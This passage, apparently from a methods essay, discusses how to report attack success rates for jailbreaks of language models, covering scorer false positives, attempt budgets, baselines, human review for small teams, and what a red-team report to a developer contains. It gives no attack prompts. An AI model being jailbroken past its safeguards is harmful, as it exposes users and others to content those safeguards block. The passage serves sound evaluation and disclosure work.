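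A comparison also fails when a plausible difference in the scorer's errors could explain the gap. Suppose a paper reports 50% for one attack and 42% for another, both within 50 attempts and without human checks. A false positive rate of 1.4% on the first attack's responses and 1.1% on the second's would produce those rates with no real successes. A weak comparison may still support a narrower claim. If people confirmed that an attack succeeded on 18 requests, it worked on those 18 regardless of the results on the rest.

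### The cost, and a version for small teams

Most of the twelve items take only a sentence to report, but the full budgets, the baseline and the human review take money and time. In the example, the team needs 10,000 attempts and about 450 reviews. The reviews alone would take 15 hours at two minutes each. Testing many attacks and models would multiply this work.

Long checklists are also easy to ignore. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources must prioritise but doesn't say what they should put first.

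A small team can reduce its work the most by making fewer attempts per request. With 10 attempts per request, the attack and the baseline together need 2,000 attempts and produce about 30 flagged responses, which one person could review in an hour. The attack's confirmed ASR@10 would be about 7%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 14%. The team could not say much about a persistent attacker, since an ASR@10 of 7% is compatible with an ASR@50 anywhere from 7% to 35%. It could still compare the attack fairly with another attack at 10 attempts.

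Cutting the number of requests instead would widen every interval, and dropping the baseline would leave the effect of repetition unknown. If the team needs the larger budget, it can save some attempts and reading by having a person check each flagged response during the run.

Small teams should spend most of their review time on flagged responses. Arawjo's software reports statistics only when there are at least 15 human labels, which must come from a random sample. But in the 100-request example, a random sample of 15 responses would contain no real success 86% of the time.

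When successes are rare, adding automatic scores to a random sample helps less than the scorer's accuracy suggests. Arawjo considers it worthwhile if the squared correlation between the scorer's verdicts and human labels is at least 0.4, at which point the scores make the labeled sample about as informative as one 1.5 times as large. The example's scorer catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags only 1% of failures, but its squared correlation is only 0.42. The reviewed positives cannot replace the random sample in Arawjo's correction, but reviewing them directly removes false successes from the reported rate.

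A small team can leave out the TPR if it says that its rate may miss some successes. It can also use one reviewer instead of two and report only two budgets. The three most useful facts to add to a headline percentage are the budget, the success criterion and the number of counted requests that a person confirmed.

### Red teaming without a success rate

A red team that only wants to find and demonstrate weaknesses doesn't need a fixed budget, a success curve, a baseline, uncertainty intervals, measured scorer errors or an advance plan, because these serve only to support a reported percentage. It can try as many variants as it likes without counting them and stop whenever it wants.

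A report to the developer still needs a success criterion and a person who checks each example against it. It should include the full prompt and response, the model version, the settings and the active safeguards, so that the developer can reproduce the problem. Resending the prompt also shows how reliably it works.

Readers can mistake counts of examples for success rates. If a team reports finding twelve jailbreaks in one model and five in another, readers may conclude that the second is safer, although the team may have spent less time on it. To support that conclusion, the team needs to provide the minimum report for both models.
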